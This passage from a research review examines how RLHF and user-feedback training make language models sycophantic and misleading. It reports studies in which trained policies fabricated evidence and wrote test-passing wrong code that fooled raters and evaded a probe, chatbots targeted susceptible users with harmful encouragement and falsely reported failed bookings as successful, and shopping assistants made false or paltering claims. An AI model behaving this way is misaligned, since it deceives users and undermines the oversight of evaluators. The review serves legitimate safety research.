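**Vagueness.** The reward models also favoured vague answers much more than people did. Human choices had about the same relationship to vagueness in the training data as in the experiment, so raters are an unlikely source of the bias.

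**Length.** The models chose the longer version about 60% of the time. The reward models often differed from people on when the longer version was better, though less often than for jargon and vagueness.

**Flattery.** People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Although their overall rates were similar, people and reward models disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected if each had flipped a coin. The AI judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, so on this test replacing people with AI judges would make the feedback more sycophantic.

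The result for flattery is compatible with the finding that people sometimes endorse misconceptions, because people can be indifferent to effusive praise and still accept a well-argued falsehood. Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that expressed an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy, and their flattering versions praised the user effusively.

Across all five features, the correlation between the feature and the choice was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so people on average slightly disliked features that the reward model favored. This is the study's strongest evidence against blaming raters for all of a reward model's errors. But the four reward models learned from the same collection of data, so they aren't four independent tests. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the choices in that collection as human, but it pools several data sets, including OffsetBias,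 which was designed to counter bias in AI evaluators. The collection's labels may therefore not simply record what raters liked.

### Teaching the reward model with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by adding training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. The original winner stayed the winner, so in the new training pairs the answer with the feature always loses.

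After this training, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had originally favoured lists as much as people did, and flattery slightly less, so training them to penalise both moved them further from human judgement.

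The correction works best when the error comes from the reward model. If raters themselves prefer a feature, lowering its reward overrules them, and researchers can no longer use agreement with human choices to judge whether the change was an improvement.

### Biases in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five open reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose developers trained them in the same way from different language models. One of the three led the RewardBench 2 ranking. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

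Length bias had reversed in several newer reward models. The researchers took school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of either 170 or 480 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but often picked it when it was long. The newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was long. Raters' preference for long answers can't explain this bias against them. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

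All five reward models penalized expressions of doubt. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Hosking and colleagues found that people also dislike cautious answers, but Fein and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results can't show whether the models' bias came from the raters.

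One audit measured sycophancy using only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. It then added an answer suggested by the user and recorded how often the reward model scored that answer highest.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
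| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. The last column also shows how much any suggestion, even a correct one, disrupts a model's choices. DeBERTa switched away from the correct answer 40% of the time even when the user endorsed it, so some of its 63% may reflect this general disruption. The Allen Institute's model almost never did so, which makes its 58% much clearer evidence that it favours agreement with the user.

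The underlying language model affects how strongly a reward model favours agreement. The three Skywork models ranged from 24% to 43% although they shared a training process, so the raters behind the data can't account for the spread.

Fein and colleagues also report two biases that earlier audits of reward models had missed. The first is sensitivity to the order of options. When they moved the correct answer to a multiple-choice question among positions A to D, every model's results changed, by between 2% and 28%. The second is sensitivity to the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, the researchers measured how natural each text was to one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but every reward model had positive or negative correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with some language models.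 Squaring these figures suggests that a familiar or unfamiliar style accounts for 4–16% of the variation in the ranking of rewards in those cases. A policy could therefore gain reward by imitating a language model whose style correlates with higher rewards.

### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining. Before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part of this list that encodes length, the researchers averaged h over long answers and over short ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction p. They then removed some or all of h's component in that direction:

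h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the component, and smaller values remove part of it. The method reduced the biases related to length and expressed doubt. It also reduced position bias in three of the models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 69.3% or above, compared with 70.1% before. In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, the link between reward and length almost vanished, and the share of correct answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

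The best removal strength (α) varied between models. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between each reward model's preference for a statement of high, medium or low confidence and whether the answer was correct. Removing the direction for confidence at α = 1 raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B. It lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one based on Llama 8B, because some of what that model encoded in the direction had been useful.

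The method failed for sycophancy. Any change that made a reward model agree less with wrong suggestions also made it agree less with right ones, or did other damage. Agreement with the user is often a mark of a good answer, and these models don't represent harmful and useful agreement separately enough for a single direction to remove only the harmful kind. Successful corrections can also have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that removing a reward for length may shift optimisation towards sycophancy and confidence.

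### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement with false beliefs, using prompts based on those of Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts, the user hesitantly suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges a correct answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons rather than AI feedback then scored all 128 answers.

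The average reward favoured correction on most prompts, but the tilt favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of them, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest. A developer who looked only at the average over all prompts could miss the ones on which training would make the policy worse.

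Part of the measured tilt toward agreement may come from style. An instruction to support the user tends to produce more encouraging and assured text, and Shapira and colleagues didn't match the two groups for length or tone. A reward model that just rewards confidence would therefore appear to favour agreement. Agreement was also harmless on some prompts, such as one where the user suggests blue as the answer to "What is your favorite color?"

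To test whether tilt predicts behaviour, the researchers divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model, which had not been instructed to agree or correct. As predicted, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. This test is easier to pass than it may sound, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. It does show that a gap between average scores for instructed answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers, including the highest-scoring ones.

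That language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. Counting tilted prompts wouldn't have predicted this, since most tilted towards correction. The overall change also depends on how large each tilt is and how often the language model agrees before training.

Shapira and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the answers, so the tilt can't be confidently attributed to raters. The rater bias B in their theory remains unmeasured for these reward models.

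### Data that outsiders can't audit

All these audits depend on what developers have chosen to publish. Shapira and colleagues note that deployed systems often use much larger reward models, and sometimes proprietary data. Anthropic's published comparisons date from 2022 and cover answers from models far weaker than today's. Sharma and colleagues could study Claude 2's reward model mainly because most of them worked at Anthropic.

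Outsiders therefore can't check whether newer guidelines, such as the instruction on Project Lily to mark down sycophancy, have changed what raters reward. Open reward models also differ so much that outsiders can't safely assume a closed one has the same biases, or even biases in the same direction. A laboratory could check both by mixing rewritten pairs into its raters' ordinary work and comparing the raters' choices with its reward model's scores.

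## Training experiments: do models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

An audit can show that a reward model scores a persuasive wrong answer above a correct one. To find out whether training on such a reward produces a policy that misleads people, researchers have to train a policy and measure how its output affects human judgement.

An early hint that models can learn to mislead raters came in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between short video clips, in work that led to today's RLHF. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The raters couldn't see depth in the clips, so training rewarded whatever looked right to them.

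### Wrong answers that raters accept

Wen and colleagues tested for the same effect in language models, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). For each question, it had to choose between the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and argue for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a Python program that had to pass every test for an algorithmic problem.

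Both base policies had about 7 billion parameters and had first learned to imitate example solutions. Wen and colleagues then trained them with PPO on three different rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on about 8,500 answers with arguments.
- Also for questions, a general reward model that had learned from about 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes on all kinds of prompts.
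- For programs, a point for passing the two easiest tests, the stand-in for human checks described earlier.

The researchers hired 35 raters through the freelancing site Upwork (mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students) and 10 students with Python experience to judge finished outputs. They did not use these verdicts in training. Raters had 3 minutes for each answer, with the passage on screen, or 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

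Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, the payment ranged from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict. An undecided programmer could take $2 for "unsure" or guess with full confidence and earn $5 on average. The scheme encouraged confident verdicts, as Wen and colleagues intended, but gave raters no reason to favour "correct" over "wrong". Wen and colleagues warn against reading the stated confidence as a true probability.

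| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the outputs after RLHF in all three set-ups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column gives the clearest measure of the harm because it covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per task. The rise in that column therefore can't come from a change in which questions the policy failed.

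After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters judged its answers less accurately than chance. Their approval of wrong answers rose about four times as much as their approval overall, which suggests that they also became less willing to accept correct answers. They had become worse at telling the two apart, not just more lenient.

Raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before, so laziness doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the policy. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The error rate rose for most raters, not just a gullible few (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programs). The programming result is the least certain of the three on this measure (p = 0.049), because only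 ten people took part.

### How the errors became persuasive

The base policy's arguments often had obvious flaws. They defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, or quoted evidence unrelated to the policy's choice. After RLHF, the policy argued consistently for a single answer, and its invented evidence looked relevant. On a question about open-access journals, the trained policy supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, which led a rater to accept it. In other cases it picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, or included a faulty causal step in an otherwise coherent argument.

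The raters didn't have time to check such an argument against the passage. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 750 words in three minutes, a fifth of the average passage. Raters could look up a quotation, but they had to judge most of the argument by whether it sounded right.

Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after RLHF, wrong programs often passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the base policy's program.

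Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Raters therefore gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, which these programs often passed. Many raters began by scanning for code that would crash on unusual input, and the trained policy wrote less of it.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. The share of correct outputs rose, and the false positive rate went up much less than with the imperfect rewards. On programs, raters also became better at knowing when they were right. The comparison suggests that the reward was responsible, because the same training method produced far less persuasion when the reward was accurate. For the reading questions, however, the comparison makes accurate rewards look a little too good. The reward there ignored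 the argument altogether, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and left many raters unsure. A reward that checks the answer and also scores the argument might still make wrong answers more persuasive.

The researchers then tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the policy's wrong programs. In earlier work, a probe had almost perfectly detected the flawed code of a model deliberately trained to write such code when it saw a trigger. A similar probe did little better than chance on programs from the RLHF-trained policy. A method that detects deliberately planted misbehaviour may therefore miss errors that became persuasive as a side effect of training.

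### A story the reward model never saw

Wen and colleagues presented their result as arising under a standard RLHF pipeline, without anyone steering the model towards deception. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. When they reran the experiment's code on the reading questions, they noticed that the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, as its answer about 98% of the time.

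This happened because the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. It said no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it could at least do the underlying task.

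The reward models had even less information. During PPO, both received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the story. Such a model can learn which arguments tend to sound right, but it cannot check them against the story.

Chandna and colleagues say the original paper didn't disclose this, but that is debatable. An appendix table by Wen and colleagues lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a later version of the critique, adds that the AI model Claude Fable 5 also found truncated inputs in the code, along with a few possible bugs in the PPO implementation that nobody had yet checked.

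Chandna and colleagues then fixed one of the three set-ups, the reading questions with the general reward, by giving both the policy and the reward model the whole story. PPO training on the learned reward now raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The repair restored the missing story text, but it also changed the model and the prompts. Llama 2 can't read such long inputs, so the researchers switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before giving its answer instead of afterwards, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions to ask for evidence and to distrust quotations that didn't match the story. To separate the effects of these changes, they ran the new model and prompts with the story cut or missing as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story accounts for most of the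 improvement. The researchers had defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the learned reward rises. That pattern disappeared even without the full story, so something about the newer model or the prompts had removed it.

Neither run involved human raters, which limits what can be concluded from the repair. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance can still learn to argue more convincingly, and detecting this would require people to judge its answers. The same is true of the policy that reached 72%, which still answered more than a quarter of the questions incorrectly. Nobody measured how often people would have believed those incorrect answers.

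For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found milder problems and ran no new training. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Such a tight limit could encourage dense code, which would account for some of the loss of readability, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

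In a reply published with the critique, the original authors defend the set-up on two grounds. First, they say they didn't intend the deception. They deliberately used flawed rewards to study flawed supervision, but they never prompted or taught the policy to deceive people, or directly rewarded it for doing so. They argue that a reward that can be gamed doesn't by itself make the resulting deception intentional, because otherwise any reward learned from human preferences would. Second, they say the set-up is realistic. Real raters can't read a long article for every answer, so withholding the article from the reward model puts it in a similar position, and popular training software commonly truncates long inputs. They concede that intent is a matter of degree and that people may draw the line elsewhere.

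### What remains of the result

The reply is more convincing about intent than about realism. Many raters do judge answers to questions they can't research, as the reports from rating work show. But even a hurried rater can search for a quotation or read the relevant paragraph, and these occasional checks make fabrication risky for the policy. According to the critique, the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model also had a tool that marked whether quotations were genuine. The reward model had neither the tool nor the text, so it was a much weaker supervisor than the people it imitated.

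The critique gives no reason to doubt that, on the reading questions, raters who had the passage accepted far more wrong answers after training. So a policy trained against a reward model can learn persuasion that also works on people it never encountered in training, which was the uncertain step in the argument. We can learn little about ordinary RLHF from the flat accuracy, however, because training can hardly improve accuracy if neither the policy nor the reward model can usually find out which answer is right.

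However, Wen and colleagues report that accuracy on the reading questions rose when they trained on true correctness. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could learn something from them, and the missing text did more damage in the reward model's inputs than in the policy's.

The programming result is more convincing. Most problem descriptions reached the policy intact, and a correct program would have earned full reward. But a program that passed two easy tests and failed the other thirty or so earned the same, so the reward did not favor the correct one. The two tests were a researcher's imitation of raters' habits and involved no learned preferences, so the experiment provides no evidence about flattery or confident language. But it shows that training against shallow checks produces work that gets past people who rely on similar checks.

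Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback generally creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how far this experiment shows that ordinary training on paid raters' judgements leads models to do so. They consider feedback from users importantly different, and Carroll had already helped to run an experiment on it.

### Training on ratings from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models. The main model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to the simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then used KTO, which learns from single rated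 examples instead of pairs, to make well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely.

They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- A user describes a temptation, such as drug use or violence, to a therapy chatbot and likes replies that encourage it.
- A user asks the chatbot to book a flight or something similar. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see that.
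- A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and enjoys it if they go ahead.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four within a few rounds, although the starting policy had rarely behaved badly except in some of its advice on new habits. The therapy chatbot encouraged the user's worst impulses. The political chatbot, which had been fairly agreeable from the start, came to endorse even extreme views. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, and many more users made that choice.

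The booking chatbot learned to claim success after a failed booking. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when it mentioned an error, so admitting the failure lowered its reward. This closely resembles the hidden error messages in the theory by Lang and colleagues. The chatbot also learned less obvious ways to avoid admitting the failure, such as asking for more details as though it hadn't tried to book yet, or questioning whether the user wanted to visit New York in such weather.

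Users in the therapy conversations would probably not all reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of them susceptible. Their background text implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users appeared independent and gave good ratings only to sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

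The covariance formula from the theory section helps explain this because it applies to each prompt separately. If users' messages contain clues to how they will rate, encouragement has a higher average reward on some prompts and a lower one on others, so training can push the policy in opposite directions at once. A policy that tells the two groups apart earns the most reward from both, while one that encouraged everybody would lose reward with 98% of users. The policy still targeted susceptible users when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so other clues were enough.

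A policy that targets only a small share of users is hard to catch. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Williams and colleagues also ran the trained policies on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often hardly changed. The policy that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model.

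Williams and colleagues point out that this kind of targeting is difficult with paid raters, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But when raters write the prompts themselves, they reveal something about themselves, which gives developers a further reason to have different people write the prompts and rate the answers.

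### What safety training and filtering did

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm. In the first, they added standard safety data to every training round, using human comparisons in which the harmless answer wins. This had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when such data made up to three quarters of the training set, but it did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model was safer and released it while it still encouraged vulnerable users.

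A plausible reason is that the safety data and the user ratings cover different prompts. A policy that can distinguish susceptible users from independent ones can also distinguish therapy conversations from typical safety questions, and so can behave differently in each. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

In the second approach, GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting. The booking chatbot stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded and learned to talk them out of booking, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter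 could identify blatant cases, but the model still became consistently harmful after training only on borderline ones that the filter had let through.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes after misreading what the user had said, and it often described steering or deceiving the user for that purpose. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about whether the chatbot intended to manipulate users. Training hadn't involved written reasoning, so the justifications may simply be text that fits the behaviour.

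The main limitation is that the researchers built the weakness into the simulated users. They call their smoking scenario unrealistic because users who make the harmful choice have a good experience and therefore rate the chatbot higher. The results show how training responds to such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. The experiments with human participants described earlier found that people rate agreeable replies somewhat higher, a much weaker tendency than rewarding encouragement to take heroin. However, targeting can emerge even when only a small minority of users give such ratings, and the same behaviour emerged in the Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues didn't run the experiment with real users because repeatedly deploying such a chatbot would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. Evidence about real users' ratings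 has to come from products, such as the 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Shopping advice before and after training

A third experiment, in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how training changed a model's honesty about facts it had been given. The paper uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth. In the main test, a customer at an online shop sees three products and their prices, and asks the assistant which of them has a particular feature. The assistant has a list of features that the customer can't see, and on some lists the relevant entry is missing.

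For 1,200 such conversations, they took the cheapest product and made three versions of its list. In one the product had the feature, in another it lacked it, and in the third the list didn't say. An AI judge then recorded what the assistant claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the assistant's list said | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
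| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training multiplied the odds of a false claim by about 16 when the assistant knew the product lacked the feature, and by about 21 when it didn't know whether the product had it. The older Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Some answers were misleading without being outright lies. When asked for a television with an OLED screen, the untrained assistant said the lists for two of the three sets didn't specify the screen type. After training, it said those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

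Perhaps training had just confused the model about the products. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it directly about each feature in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave to "true" as a measure of its belief, p. They compared this with what it told the customer, y, which is 1 for a positive claim and 0 for a negative one:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is 0 if a model's claims match its beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because its claims are always the opposite of its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model's multiple-choice answers still contained information that its advice to customers reflected less closely than before. A probability from a multiple-choice question is only a rough measure of belief, but the result is hard to explain as simple forgetting.

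The training also made the assistant more likely to palter, which means to mislead with literally true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A paltering answer lowered the value of the customer's decision by about 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, on a scale where buying a product without the feature scores −1 and buying the cheapest suitable one scores +1. Customers were more satisfied after training, and over 80% of conversations got the top rating.

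The same trained model changed less outside the shopping task. Paltering rose by 57.8% in that task, but by only 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 requests to AI assistants and 4.1% on political questions. These figures depend on how an AI judge interpreted the style of the responses. Human labellers given the same task agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, although the AI judge matched their majority verdict 70–90% of the time. The figures on false claims are more reliable because the feature lists show which claims were true.

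No human preferences went into training the models in *Machine Bullshit*, which came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In that project, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It compared about 10,000 pairs of conversations and picked the one it preferred in each. It chose right after the conversations, before it could learn whether the product had the feature. At that point, an assistant that says yes sounds more helpful than one that says no, and the customer can't tell when the answer is a lie. When the researchers revealed the outcome before asking for a rating, most of the problem disappeared. *Machine Bullshit* therefore shows what ratings given too early can do to a model, but not that human shoppers would have given those ratings.

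### The conditions under which exploitation appeared

All the policies that learned to mislead had a reward that was blind to something important, or that put a price on honesty.

| Experiment | Source of the reward | What it couldn't see | Could an honest answer earn as much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Reward model | The story | Sometimes, but the policy rarely knew the answer |
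| Wen and colleagues, programs | Two easy tests | Failures on all other tests | Yes, but no more than a program that passed two tests |
| Williams and colleagues, bookings | Simulated user | The failed booking | No, users disliked hearing about errors |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy | Simulated user | Nothing in the conversation | Not with susceptible users |
| Liang and colleagues, shopping | Simulated customer | The product's features | Only if the product had the feature |

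The simulated therapy users saw everything the chatbot wrote and still rewarded bad advice because of their own preferences, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Models can also exploit raters even when they could do the task honestly. The programming policy could have written correct programs, but because the checking was weak, the extra work would have brought no additional reward.

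Two runs had better supervision, and in both the policy improved at the task itself. In the repaired reading experiment, the policy and the reward model could both read the story. In the other run, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness. The repaired experiment is more relevant to ordinary RLHF because its reward still came from a learned model, which was good enough once it could read the story. However, it was a single set-up that changed several things at once and included no human judgments. It therefore supports the idea that being able to earn reward honestly protects against exploitation, but does not show how much.

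Paid rating work falls somewhere between these cases. A rater with ten minutes and a search engine catches many false claims, and current models can answer most everyday questions correctly, so answering honestly is usually the easier way to get a good rating. The conditions are closer to those of the failed experiments when a task is too hard for the model, when the rater can't see the files or web pages behind an answer, or when checking the answer would take longer than the time limit. Fewer of the same tasks will be too hard for more capable models, but developers also give those models longer and more difficult work, which is harder for raters to check.

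## Deployed systems: user votes, leaderboards and the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had used user ratings in the training. The company unintentionally ran the kind of experiment that Williams and colleagues could only simulate, and OpenAI holds nearly all of the evidence.

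### What changed in training

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail.

ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it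 does so in general.

A new signal can have this effect even if nothing is wrong with the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores a plain answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 0.8 higher. If user feedback makes up a share w of the total reward, the flattering answer's advantage is:

0.8w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.3w − 0.5

The plain answer scores higher until w reaches about 0.38. If 30% of answers are flattering before training and β = 5, as in the theory section's worked example, training lowers the share of flattering answers to 20% when w is 0.3 but raises it to 48% when w is 0.5.

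Testing changes one at a time can miss such a reversal. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each one in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own. If a flattering answer starts 0.2 behind and each of three changes adds 0.1 to its score, it stays behind in every separate test, but the three changes together put it 0.1 ahead.

### Why the update shipped

OpenAI's tests on prepared prompts generally looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these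 few impressions against the good figures and launched because users had responded well.

The user trial was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the model had just been trained on. It also measured choices between two answers and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, the trial has the same error as the training. The expert testers were better placed to notice a fault that users liked and no test measured.

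The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might help a little, but fully addressing sycophancy would require bigger changes in how companies train models.

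### How much outsiders can conclude

OpenAI's account of the launch decision is credible partly because the company had little to gain from the embarrassing admission that it went ahead despite its own testers' doubts.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals, the size of the increase in sycophancy, or results from a version trained without the thumbs signal. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the primary signal came from paid raters.

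The two accounts also leave it unclear whether earlier versions learned from thumbs ratings. The first describes these ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI shapes its models, but the second says the update introduced an additional reward signal based on them. If earlier versions did learn from them, the problem may be how much weight the ratings received, rather than their use at all.

### Votes without wages or guidelines

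The voting site Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, gives outsiders a better view of what users reward because its operators publish many of the votes. Voters can declare a tie, and they learn the models' names only after voting.

Nobody pays these voters, times them or reviews their choices, so a bias in their votes can't come from a tight deadline or fear of a reviewer, as it might in paid rating work. A small group of voters is also less likely to dominate than among paid raters. According to Arena, the site collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in its first three months, fewer than three per address on average.

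Voters are only loosely comparable to paid raters, because they choose their own questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, note that the site's users are disproportionately software developers. One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that reward models use, but it gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. On the site's scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, the formula is:

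P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of j − score of i) / 400))

A 100-point lead in score corresponds to winning 64% of the time. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe human satisfaction as the ultimate measure of a model, so the score measures approval rather than true quality.

### Separating style from substance

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. To find out how much of this was due to presentation, the group added style to the formula:

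P(voter prefers A to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄)

Here s is a model's strength. The four values of d are the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists, and each γ is the estimated effect of the corresponding difference on votes. Fitting s and γ together gives scores that estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. The ranking changed, so style accounted for part of the original ranking.

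Of the features with available estimates, length mattered most by far. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later version of the analysis, reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headers. If each coefficient is the change in log-odds for a difference of one standard deviation, the longer answer would win about 56% of otherwise even contests, and the answer with more headers would win just under 51%.

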